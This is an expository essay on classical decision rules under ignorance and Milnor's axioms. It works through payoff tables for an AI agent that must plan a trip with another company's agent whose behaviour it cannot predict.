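# Decision rules for AI agents that cannot predict the agents around them

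## Decisions that depend on agents one cannot predict

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when the result depends partly on things outside their control. Its standard advice is for an agent that knows, or can judge, how probable the various possibilities are. In a decision under ignorance, the agent can list the possibilities but has no probabilities for them. Around the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians and economists proposed several rules for such decisions, including maximin, which picks the act with the best worst case. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared these rules by the axioms they satisfy. "Nature" here means whatever settles the outcome without wanting anything, such as the weather.

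AI agents now face choices of this kind with a counterpart in place of nature. A counterpart is another agent, human or AI, whose conduct affects the result and whom the deciding agent cannot predict. Personal assistants have made such encounters common. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and in December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), advertises to users that Muse can "negotiate on their behalf". An agent that buys and negotiates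 will deal with sellers, clerks and other people's agents about whom it knows nothing.

An agent's assumptions about agents it cannot predict matter for safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists "baseline assumptions", meaning what an agent takes for granted about the unknown properties of others, among the traits that help predict how encounters between agents turn out. It adds that these assumptions may heavily influence how easily others can exploit the agent. A rule for decisions under ignorance is one way to set these assumptions.

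### The payoff table

*Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) introduces the standard decision table with a traveller who must choose between walking and taking a bus. The rows are the acts, walking and taking the bus, and the columns are the states, heavy and light traffic. States must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so exactly one is true. The bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking is worth −1 either way.

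If the traveller knows that heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus is worth −0.5 on average and walking is worth −1, so the bus is better. The bus remains better on average until the probability of heavy traffic reaches two thirds. Without any probability, the traveller cannot calculate these averages, and cannot tell from the table alone whether the probability of heavy traffic is above or below two thirds.

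Writers disagree about what to call this situation. Bradley calls it risk when the agent knows the probabilities, uncertainty when it can at least judge them, and ignorance when it knows nothing about the states, but acknowledges that others draw these distinctions differently. In the chapter *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, Luce and Raiffa (2012, first published in 1957) use "uncertainty" for problems described only by acts and states. Nehama (2017), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, lists "ambiguity", "complete ignorance" and "Knightian uncertainty" as further names for unknown probabilities.

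Even an agent that knows nothing about the others can assign probabilities to their behaviour, equal ones if need be, and maximise its average payoff. But Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that a policy trained against one fixed distribution of partners is optimal only for that distribution. If the distribution was invented, the policy may not be optimal for the partners the agent actually meets. An agent that has evidence about the others should still use it. Nehama expects players to do so and treats ignorance as the extreme case, which does not include an agent that has dealt with a thousand similar sellers.

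Each cell gives a payoff, which is the utility to the deciding agent of one act in one state. The counterpart's payoffs are not shown. Several of the rules average payoffs or subtract one from another, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. The usual utility scale, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is based on preferences between gambles with known odds. If an agent finds an outcome as good as an even chance of the best and the worst outcome, the utility of that outcome lies halfway between theirs. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but changing them does not affect the ratio between two differences. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 2 and 3, the first gap is twice the second, and it stays twice as large when the scale is changed.

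Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, calls it "perhaps a bit odd" to demand probabilistic axioms of an agent and then build a theory that rejects probabilities. The two are compatible if one separates roulette wheels from horse races, a distinction that Nehama takes from Anscombe and Aumann. An agent can know the odds on a wheel, and so have a well-defined attitude to gambles, while having no odds for a race between horses it has never seen. Maskin also shows that without gambles, when outcomes are only ranked, the results that single out the Hurwicz rule (a weighted average of an act's best and worst payoff) and the principle of insufficient reason (equal weight on every state) no longer hold. A modified result for maximin still holds, provided that between any two unequally good outcomes there is always a third. This difference makes sense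 because stretching one part of the scale can change an average but not which payoff is smallest.

### How a counterpart becomes a column

Game theory is the usual tool when the unknown element is another agent, and Bradley leaves such cases out of his survey for that reason. But a game, as Luce and Raiffa describe it, reduces the player's uncertainty by assuming that each player knows what the others want and that the others will do whatever seems to serve those wants. Neither assumption is safe when the other player is a stranger's software agent. A player can instead treat that agent as part of the environment and give each thing it might do a column in the decision table. Nehama shows that when a player takes as given how each kind of opponent would act, and is ignorant only of which kind it faces, its problem has the same form as that of a lone decision maker who does not know the state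 of the world.

The modeller chooses what each column of the table represents, and this choice changes the problem. In the simplest version, each column is a single action, such as the other driver yielding or not yielding. This works for one encounter in which neither side sees the other's move first.

For longer interactions, the natural entry is a policy, a full plan that says what an agent does after every history of events. Villin and colleagues define it as a probability distribution over an agent's actions, conditional on everything the agent has observed and done so far. They note that when the partners' policies are held fixed, the partners become part of the environment, and each combination of partners is in effect a different environment. The drawback is that the number of columns grows quickly. Suppose that in each round the agent has two acts, and the counterpart can help or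 hinder and sees the agent's earlier acts. One round gives 2 columns. Two rounds give 8, because the counterpart's plan consists of a first move and a reply to each of the agent's two possible first acts. Three rounds give 128, even without plans that involve chance.

A third possible heading is the counterpart's type, which in Nehama's model means its preferences. The agent knows which types are possible but has no probabilities for them. A type determines no payoff until one assumes how an agent with those preferences behaves, so using types brings back part of the game theorist's optimism. Nehama's example is a buyer facing a seller who values an item at somewhere between 10 and 30. In one of the equilibria he works out, sellers who value the item at more than 15 ask for 35 and all the others ask for 15. If values are whole numbers, a buyer who lists types has 21 columns, and one who lists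 asking prices has 2. A rule that weights every column equally therefore gives the high price a probability of 15/21 in the first table and 1/2 in the second, even though the seller behaves the same way in both.

Bradley holds that many representations of a problem are permissible and that a good theory should give the same answer whichever of them the agent finds useful. This requirement is hard to meet when the states describe what other agents do, because there are so many defensible ways to classify their behavior.

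Reading across a row of the decision table makes sense only if choosing that act does not change which state is true. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose format modern decision theory uses, therefore required states to be causally independent of the act, as Bradley explains. Traffic on the traveller's route roughly meets this condition, but a counterpart's behaviour may not, because the counterpart can observe the agent and respond.

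Using the counterpart's whole policies as the columns of the decision table solves part of this problem. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other side first fails to and never cooperates again after that. Against this strategy, the agent's opening move determines the counterpart's action in the second round, so a table with those actions as columns is worthless. When the columns are policies, grim trigger is a single column that doesn't change with what the agent does. The agent's options, listed in the rows, must then be policies too.

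A table of each side's possible actions can mislead an agent whose counterpart is able to read its code. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. In the table, defecting scores higher whether the counterpart cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), but an agent that defects against this program never gets the 4, because the program defects too. The table's columns can instead list the counterpart's possible programs, but then its rows must list the agent's possible programs, and the agent's designers make the choice rather than the agent.

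Copies raise a different problem. Two instances of the same agent will tend to choose alike, although neither choice causes the other. Savage's condition is therefore strictly met, but each agent's choice is still evidence of what the other will choose. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should act on that evidence. Neither problem arises when the uncertainty is about nature rather than other agents.

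Villin and colleagues state the independence assumption in a form that suits deployed systems, where the distribution of partners does not depend on the learner's choice of policy. This seems reasonable for one agent among strangers, but it is less plausible for an agent with millions of users, because sellers who deal with it every day can learn its habits and adjust to them.

### A running example

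Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with partners without training together or agreeing on anything beforehand. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005. The paper extends it to language models that must work together in ordinary language without shared training or an agreed protocol. Villin and colleagues define the setting by three assumptions: there is no prior coordination, the learner does not control its teammates, and all parties have at least a partly shared objective.

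An agent that meets a stranger cannot assume that they share an objective. Suppose an agent has to arrange a trip for its user and a friend, whose own agent comes from another company. The friend's agent may be passive, doing what it is asked but initiating nothing. It may cooperate and do its part of the planning. It may obstruct the plan, or it may pursue a project of its own and work on the trip only when that suits it. Each of these describes behavior over the whole task, so the columns of the decision table represent coarse policies rather than single moves. The agent has no probabilities for these policies, and the example assumes that the list is complete, though real lists seldom are.

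| Act | Passive | Joins the plan | Obstructs | Own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the work with checks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Work alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stake everything on the joint plan | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint plan with a fallback | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are stipulated, but they fit a plausible scenario. Sharing the work means handing over small pieces and checking each one, which goes well if the counterpart does as it is asked and badly if it is trying to spoil the result. Working alone yields 1 whatever the counterpart does. The joint plan has the highest payoff, but only if the counterpart takes initiative. A fallback, such as a hotel room that the agent can cancel, lowers the payoff by a point when the plan succeeds and raises it by a point when the counterpart sits idle. It doesn't help when the counterpart obstructs or wanders off, because the agent finds out too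 late.

No act is at least as good as all the others in every state, so comparing the acts state by state does not settle the choice. Knowing the probability that the counterpart joins would settle some of the comparisons. For example, staking everything does better on average than working alone exactly when that probability is above one quarter, but an agent under ignorance cannot tell whether it is.

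The agent can also choose at random. A mixed act is a lottery with known odds over the ordinary acts. Its payoff in each state is the average of their payoffs in that state, weighted by those odds, a convention that Nehama and Maskin both follow. Tossing a fair coin between sharing with checks and staking everything gives 1, 3, 0 and 0.5, which matches the joint plan with a fallback in the first three states and beats it by half a point in the last. This counts against the fallback only if the agent's user would accept a coin toss and the counterpart would behave the same way after seeing the result, and the table covers neither condition.

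## Five decision rules applied to one payoff table

Each of the five classical rules reduces an act's row of the payoff table to one number and compares the acts by that number. Below, u(a, s) is the payoff of act a in state s, and n is the number of states. In the trip-planning table, each of the four acts is the choice of at least one rule.

### Averages and extremes

The principle of insufficient reason gives every state the same weight and picks the act with the highest average payoff:

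Average(a) = [u(a, s₁) + u(a, s₂) + … + u(a, sₙ)] / n

The agent adds up each row and divides by the number of columns. Maskin leaves out the division, which doesn't change the ranking because all rows have the same length. Jacob Bernoulli first formulated the principle, but the decision rule is also known as the Laplace criterion, after Pierre-Simon Laplace. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* finds the probability of an event by counting cases. Two tosses of a coin can come out in four ways, three of which include heads, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. The count is valid only if the cases are equally possible, and Laplace calls judging their possibilities "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". The decision rule treats the states as equally possible whenever the agent has no reason to think one more likely than another. Sinn (1980) defends this, arguing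 that under complete ignorance it is wise to give each of n states a probability of 1/n.

Sharing the work with checks has payoffs of 2, 2, 0 and 1, an average of 1.25. The other three acts each average 1, so the agent shares the work with checks.

Maximin ignores everything about an act except its security level, the worst payoff it can give:

Security level(a) = the smallest u(a, s) over all states s

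The agent finds the smallest number in each row and picks the row in which that number is largest. Abraham Wald introduced the rule into statistics. MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, traces it to a 1939 paper, while Sinn dates it to 1945. Wald spoke of "minimax" because he worked with losses, or negative payoffs, and minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the smallest payoff. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, thinks it likely that Wald owed much to John von Neumann's theory of two-person games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The mathematics of the rule thus came from contests with an opponent, and Wald applied it to problems where the unknown is a fact about the world.

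In the trip example, maximin picks working alone, which has a security level of 1, because every other row contains a zero. If working alone were impossible, maximin would rank the other three acts equally. A lexicographic version of the rule, which Maskin also studies, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. It would choose sharing with checks over either form of the joint plan, because the second-worst payoff is 1 for sharing with checks and 0 for both forms of the joint plan.

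Maximax is the opposite extreme and considers only the best payoff:

Best payoff(a) = the largest u(a, s) over all states s

The largest payoffs in the four rows are 2, 1, 4 and 3, in the order of the table, so maximax selects the joint plan.

The Hurwicz rule lies between the two and takes a weighted average of an act's best and worst payoffs:

H(a) = α × best payoff(a) + (1 − α) × security level(a)

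The optimism weight α is a number from 0 to 1 that the agent or its designer must choose beforehand. The rule is maximin when α is 0 and maximax when α is 1. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in a three-page discussion paper in February 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. Accounts of the rule can differ on which payoff α weights. Maskin applies it to the best payoff, as does the formula in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), but the sentence introducing that formula describes α as the weight on the worst payoff.

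Three of the acts have a worst payoff of 0, so their scores are α times their best payoff: 2α for sharing, 4α for staking everything and 3α for the plan with a fallback. Working alone scores 1 whatever α is. Staking everything therefore scores higher than working alone when α is above 1/4. Below 1/4 the agent works alone, and at exactly 1/4 the two acts tie.

One quarter is also the probability of the counterpart joining above which staking everything has a higher average payoff than working alone. The two thresholds match because staking everything yields its best payoff in one column and its worst in all the others. In general, α is the weight on an act's best payoff, whichever state produces it, so it is not the probability of any particular state. Sharing the work reaches its best payoff if the counterpart is passive or joins, while staking everything does so only if the counterpart joins.

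According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz was less interested in this formula than in the whole class of rules that use only the best and worst payoffs. The weights could, for instance, vary with the gap between the two. In the trip example, staking everything, sharing and the fallback all have the same worst payoff, so staking everything ranks at least as high as the other two if the rule never counts a higher best payoff against an act. Under any such rule, the choice is between staking everything and working alone.

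### Regret

Minimax regret compares each payoff with what the agent could have had in the same state. It takes two steps:

Regret(a, s) = the largest u(b, s) over all acts b − u(a, s)

Largest regret(a) = the largest Regret(a, s) over all states s

The agent finds the highest number in each column, subtracts every entry in the column from it, and then picks the row whose largest difference is smallest. Sinn credits the rule to both Niehans (1948) and Savage (1951). Savage called these differences "loss". He disliked the word "regret" because he thought it was "charged with emotion" and wrongly suggested that people always find out how much better they could have done. "Regret" is now the usual term, but the calculation doesn't require the agent to feel anything or to learn afterwards which state was true.

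Savage at first took minimax regret to be Wald's idea. In the problems that Wald treated as typical, the best available payoff in every state is zero, so regret is the negative of the payoff and minimax regret coincides with maximin. Wald later explicitly disowned the idea, but Savage still claimed little or no originality because Wald had "more than foreshadowed" it. Minimax regret and maximin rank the acts identically whenever all the columns have the same highest payoff. In the trip example the highest payoffs are 2, 4, 1 and 1, so they can rank the acts differently. Subtracting each payoff from the highest in its column gives the regret table.

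| Act | Passive | Joins the plan | Obstructs | Own project | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the work with checks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Work alone | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stake everything on the joint plan | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint plan with a fallback | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule picks the joint plan with a fallback because its payoff is never more than 1 below the best available in any state. The plan is not the best act in any of the four states, so an agent that knew how the counterpart would behave would never choose it. Working alone, the choice of maximin, ranks last here because its payoff is 3 below the best if the counterpart is willing to join.

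### What the rules need to know

The fallback, a hotel room that the agent can cancel, shows how much a rule's result depends on which cells it uses. Compared with staking everything, the fallback lowers the payoff by one point if the counterpart joins and raises it by one point if the counterpart is passive. Maximin uses only the lowest payoff in each row, which neither change affects. Maximax uses only the highest, and the Hurwicz rule uses both the highest and the lowest. Each of these two rules reflects the loss, which reduces the best payoff from 4 to 3, but not the gain, which is in a cell that is neither the best nor the worst in its row. Insufficient reason weights every cell in the row equally, so the loss and the gain cancel out. Minimax regret compares each payoff with the highest in its column. Staking everything fell furthest short of that highest payoff when the counterpart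 was passive, and the fallback halves that shortfall.

These differences affect how much work it takes to apply a rule. To use maximin, an agent needs to know only the worst payoff of each act. To use regret, it needs to know the best available payoff in every state. If the columns are a counterpart's policies, this means finding the agent's best reply to each policy before computing the regrets.

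The rules also differ in how they depend on the utility scale. Doubling every payoff, or adding 10 to all of them, changes none of the five choices, but stretching only part of the scale can change some of them. Suppose full success of the joint plan is worth 10 instead of 4, with all other payoffs unchanged. The outcomes keep their order, so maximin still chooses working alone and maximax still chooses staking everything. Insufficient reason switches from sharing to staking everything, which now averages 2.5. Minimax regret also switches to staking everything, because the fallback is now 7 short of the best when the counterpart joins, while staking everything is never more than 2 short. Both rules switch as soon as the value of success passes 5. The threshold for the Hurwicz rule falls from 1/4 to 1/10.

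A designer who can rank the outcomes, but can't tell whether success is worth 4 or 6, can still apply maximin and maximax to ordinary acts. The other three rules may require more than a ranking. Maximin also requires more if the agent can choose among acts at random, because the payoff of a mixed act is an average.

### Choosing at random

Mixed acts, in which a lottery with known odds picks the act, can change the results of both maximin and minimax regret. Suppose the agent has time to try one of two booking formats, only one of which the friend's agent accepts. It can instead ask its user to phone the friend.

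| Act | Accepts only format A | Accepts only format B |
|---|---|---|
| Send format A | 4 | 0 |
| Send format B | 0 | 4 |
| Ask the user to phone | 1 | 1 |

Without mixed acts, maximin selects the phone call, which has a security level of 1, compared with 0 for either format. Minimax regret also selects the phone call, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for either format. A fair coin toss between the formats is a mixed act with an expected payoff of 2 in both states, so its security level and largest regret are both 2. If the agent can use the toss, both rules rank it above the phone call.

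Tossing a coin raises the lowest expected payoff because the two formats fail in different states. The agent will still end up with 4 or 0, never the average of 2. But on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, a gamble with known odds is worth exactly its average, so the payoffs already reflect any dislike the user has of such gambles. The toss must be independent of which format the other agent accepts, a condition Savage places on mixed acts in general.

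An agent using insufficient reason never needs to toss the coin. As Savage points out for an agent that has probabilities, a weighted average cannot be greater than all the numbers in it, so no mixture does better than its best component. An agent using maximax also gains nothing from the coin, because mixing cannot raise the highest payoff. Under the Hurwicz rule, the toss scores 2 and each format scores 4α, so the agent tosses the coin if α is below 1/2 and sends one of the formats if α is above 1/2.

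Mixing can also make a difference under only one of the two cautious rules. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet of one unit on an event to which the person assigns no probability. Betting pays 1 or −1, and declining pays 0. Under maximin, the person declines, and tossing a coin can't improve on that, since any chance of betting brings the security level below 0. Under minimax regret, betting and declining each have a largest regret of 1, because the person may lose a unit by betting or miss winning one by declining. Letting a fair coin decide reduces the largest regret to 1/2.

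Another of Savage's examples involves inspection, so it is closer to the situation of an agent that checks a counterpart's work. Three numbered coins are each a penny or a dime, and exactly one differs from the other two. A person has to name the odd coin's denomination, and loses 8 for a wrong answer and 1 for looking at one of the coins. Without looking, the person can hold the largest regret to 4 by choosing the answer with a coin toss. Always looking at the same coin is worse, with a largest regret of at least 5, because seeing one penny leaves open whether it is the odd coin. The best act is to pick a coin at random, look at it and name the other denomination. This fails only if the person picked the odd coin, which has probability 1/3, so the regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in every state.

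The example also includes a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Neither affects regret, because the person pays or receives it regardless of the answer. But they do change the worst payoffs, which now all occur when the odd coin is a penny. A person following maximin therefore answers "penny" without looking, which guarantees a payoff of at least −10.

In the trip example, mixed acts do not improve on the best ordinary act under either rule. Working alone is still the best act under maximin, because no other act has a positive payoff if the counterpart obstructs. For minimax regret, the regrets in the first two columns of the regret table sum to 4 for working alone and 2 for each of the other acts. Any mixture therefore has regrets totaling at least 2 across those columns, and a regret of at least 1 in one of them. The fallback already has a maximum regret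 of 1.

A fair coin toss between sharing the work and staking everything also has a maximum regret of 1, with regrets of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. For such ties, Savage adds an admissibility test, which excludes an act if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This test excludes the fallback, so an agent that accepts mixed acts and follows Savage's full procedure would toss the coin.

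## Milnor's axioms and the rules they single out

Applying the five rules to one table shows that they disagree, but it gives no reason to prefer any of them. To find reasons, Milnor listed properties that a sensible rule should have and worked out which rules have them. He wrote *Games Against Nature* as a RAND memorandum and published it in the 1954 collection *Decision Processes*. In a review of the collection, Suppes (1955) named it as one of the articles with definitive results. Milnor showed that insufficient reason, maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret each lack at least one of the properties. He then found, for each of these rules, a set of properties that no other rule has in full. His analysis covers maximax, the fifth rule, as the Hurwicz rule with α = 1.

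According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz also used axioms to characterise his own class of rules at the end of 1951, and he credited those axioms to the statistician Herman Chernoff.

### The ten axioms

Milnor's axioms concern how a decision rule ranks all the acts in a payoff table. Below, a ≽ b means the rule ranks act a at least as high as act b, a ≻ b means it ranks a higher, and a ~ b means it ranks them equally. Maskin restates nine of the ten axioms, and Puppe and Schlag (2006) state the other, special row adjunction, under a different name in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*.

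| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the acts in a table without contradiction | a ≽ b or b ≽ a; if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c |
| Symmetry | The numbering of acts and states makes no difference | Replacing u(a, s) with u(a, π(s)), where π rearranges the states, leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Strong domination | An act that is better than another in every state ranks above it | If u(a, s) > u(b, s) for every s, then a ≻ b |
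| Continuity | A ranking that holds all the way to a limit does not reverse there | If a ≽ b in each of a series of tables converging to u, then a ≽ b in u |
| Linearity | The zero point and unit of the whole table make no difference | λu(a, s) + μ, with λ > 0, gives the same ranking as u(a, s) |
| Row adjunction | Adding an act does not change the ranking of the old acts | a ≽ b with act c in the table exactly when a ≽ b without it |
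| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state makes no difference | Replacing u(a, t) with u(a, t) + k, for every a and one state t, leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into identical copies makes no difference | Adding a state t′ with u(a, t′) = u(a, t) for every a leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally ranked acts is at least as good as either | If a ~ b and u(c, s) = ½u(a, s) + ½u(b, s) for every s, then c ≽ a |
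| Special row adjunction | Adding an act does not change the ranking of the old acts, provided that in no state is it better than all of them | As for row adjunction, if for every s some old act d has u(d, s) ≥ u(c, s) |

Strong domination is the least controversial of these axioms. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, and says the difficulty is in choosing among acts that no other act dominates, such as the four in the trip-planning table.

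Maskin regards most of the axioms as reasonable in general, and only symmetry and column duplication as expressing ignorance. An agent that thought its counterpart more likely to join than to obstruct could reasonably break symmetry, because it would care which of those two columns held the high payoff. Column duplication requires the ranking of the acts to stay the same if, say, the agent splits "obstructs" into deliberate obstruction and obstruction through a software fault, with the same payoffs in both columns. Maskin thinks this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any other.

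Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that symmetry is not a hidden assumption that all states are equally probable, because maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also satisfy it but do not in general rank acts as if the states were equally probable.

Column linearity is easy to confuse with linearity. Linearity concerns adding the same constant to every entry in the table, which only moves the zero point of the utility scale. Column linearity concerns adding a constant to every entry for one state, like the tax and bonus that changed maximin's answer in Savage's coin example.

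| Axiom | Insufficient reason | Maximin | Maximax | Hurwicz (0 < α < 1) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
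| Column duplication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Special row adjunction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admissibility (not one of the ten) | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Minimax regret satisfies ordering only within a single table. In an example from *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), the rule prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z when only two options are available at a time. With all three in one table there is no such cycle, because each option then has one fixed largest regret.

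### From axioms to rules

The proofs for insufficient reason, the Hurwicz rule and maximin share two steps. Row adjunction makes the ranking of two acts depend only on their own payoffs, so a proof can add other acts for comparison and then drop them. Symmetry makes the order of the payoffs in a row irrelevant. If a rule ranked an act with payoffs (3, 0) above one with payoffs (0, 3), it would have to rank (0, 3) above (3, 0) after the columns were exchanged, because each act keeps its rank. But the new table is the original with the acts renumbered, so the rule would also have to rank (3, 0) higher, which is a contradiction. The two acts must therefore rank equally. Repeated exchanges extend this result to any rearrangement of a longer row.

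Insufficient reason is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. To see why, suppose act b differs from act a only in that t units of payoff have moved from one state to another. By column linearity, the agent can subtract whatever the two acts have in common from each column. This leaves t in one state for act a, t in a different state for act b, and zeros everywhere else. Each row is a rearrangement of the other, so a ~ b. Moving payoff between states therefore never changes an act's rank, so the agent can level out any row until every state has the row's average. Sharing the work with checks, (2, 2, 0, 1), becomes 1.25 in every state, and staking everything on the joint plan, (0, 4, 0, 0), becomes 1 in every state. By strong domination, sharing ranks higher. The proof gives the states equal weights even though none of the five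 axioms refers to probability.

There are other routes to the same rule. Maskin reaches it without column linearity, from ordering, row adjunction, admissibility, continuity, symmetry and linearity, plus a requirement that adding states in which all the acts are equally good should not affect the choice. (Linearity is missing from the wording of his theorem, but the proof relies on it.)

Column duplication leads somewhere quite different. Continuity and strong domination together imply that an act at least as good as another in every state cannot rank below it. Let m be an act's worst payoff and M its best. The argument then takes three lines:

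(m, M) ~ (M, m), by symmetry

(m, M, M) ~ (M, m, m), after duplicating the second column

(m, M, M) ~ (m, m, M), after rearranging the row on the right

In every state, an act (m, x, M), with x anywhere between m and M, is at least as good as (m, m, M) and no better than (m, M, M). Those two acts rank equally, so (m, x, M) ranks equally with them whatever x is. The same argument works for longer rows, so only an act's best and worst payoffs affect its rank. Sharing the work, with payoffs of 2, 2, 0 and 1, therefore ranks no higher than an act with payoffs of 2, 0, 0 and 0.

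Adding linearity gives the Hurwicz rule. By strong domination, an act whose worst payoff is 0 and whose best is 1 ranks below any constant payoff above 1 and above any constant payoff below 0. The cut-off, α, therefore lies somewhere from 0 to 1, and by continuity the act ranks equally with a constant payoff of α. By linearity, this still holds when every payoff is multiplied by M − m and then increased by m, so an act with worst payoff m and best payoff M ranks equally with a constant payoff of αM + (1 − α)m, which is its Hurwicz score. Strong domination ranks higher constants above lower ones, so the agent ranks acts by their scores. The same α applies however large the stakes are, but the axioms don't fix its value, so a designer who accepts all seven still has to choose it. Maskin shows that continuity is nearly dispensable here. If the ban on ranking an act below one that is nowhere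 better is itself an axiom, a rule that satisfies the other axioms without continuity still makes only choices that the Hurwicz rule permits for some α, though it may break ties in its own way.

Replacing linearity with convexity gives maximin. Maskin reproduces the table that Milnor used for this step:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | m | ½(m + M) | ½(m + M) |
| b | m | m | M |
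| c | m | M | m |

Acts b and c rank equally by symmetry, and act a is an even mixture of them, so by convexity a ranks at least as high as b. But a has the same worst payoff as b and a lower best payoff, so it cannot rank higher than b, and the two must rank equally. Halving the distance between an act's best and worst payoffs therefore does not change its rank. Repeating the step brings the best payoff arbitrarily close to the worst, so by continuity the act ranks equally with a constant payoff of m, and its rank depends only on its worst payoff.

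The same table shows why the Hurwicz rule fails convexity. If m is 0 and M is 4, acts b and c each score 4α and their mixture scores 2α, so the mixture ranks lower whenever α is above zero. With two states, the rule fails convexity only if α is above one half. Reversing convexity, so that an even mixture of equally ranked acts is never better than either act, singles out maximax. The proof is a mirror image of the earlier one.

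Minimax regret needs ordering, symmetry, strong domination, continuity, column linearity, column duplication and convexity. Row adjunction has to be replaced by special row adjunction. Column linearity lets the agent subtract the highest payoff in each column from every entry in that column, which turns each payoff into the negative of a regret. Special row adjunction then lets the agent add an act that pays zero in every state, because zero is now the highest number in each column. Once that act is in the table, the agent can add any act whose payoffs are all zero or less, and the proof for maximin requires no others. The rule must therefore apply maximin to the negative regrets, which means minimising the largest regret.

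Puppe and Schlag think that column linearity has "little intuitive appeal", and follow Chernoff in using an independence axiom for this step. Suppose there is a known probability that the agent's choice will have no effect, in which case the outcome may depend on the state but not on the act. The axiom requires the agent to rank its acts as if that possibility did not exist. For example, if a user cancels one plan in ten, regardless of which plan the assistant chooses, the assistant would rank the plans as though the user never cancelled.

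### Why no rule satisfies every axiom

Five of the axioms force the agent to average, and averages change when a state is split in two. This already implies that insufficient reason's axioms are inconsistent with column duplication, but a direct derivation shows where the conflict arises. By symmetry, (1, 0) ~ (0, 1). Duplicating the second column gives (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 1), and rearranging the row on the left gives (0, 1, 0) ~ (0, 1, 1). Column linearity allows the agent to subtract 1 from the second column:

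(0, 0, 0) ~ (0, 0, 1)

An extra unit of payoff in the third state therefore does not change an act's rank. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two states, and by column linearity, it holds whatever the act's payoffs in the remaining states. Adding one unit to each state in turn therefore changes (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) without changing its rank. But strong domination requires (1, 1, 1) to rank higher, which is a contradiction.

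Therefore, no rule can satisfy ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication together. Insufficient reason violates column duplication. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule violate column linearity, and minimax regret violates row adjunction.

Someone who finds column linearity unconvincing might hope to drop it and keep everything else. Gustafsson shows that this hope fails if one also wants admissibility, the test that Savage added to minimax regret. His proof comes down to one table:

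| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Act a has the same payoff in states 2 and 3, and so does b. By column duplication, a and b therefore compare as (2, 1) and (1, 2) do, and by symmetry they rank equally. Exchanging states 1 and 3 turns b into c, so b and c also rank equally. So a and c rank equally, although c is better in state 2 and no worse in any other state. The proof uses row adjunction and the transitivity part of the ordering axiom, but not column linearity. Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to how the agent divides up the states is a problem for every plausible rule, and so is not a special objection to the principle of insufficient reason.

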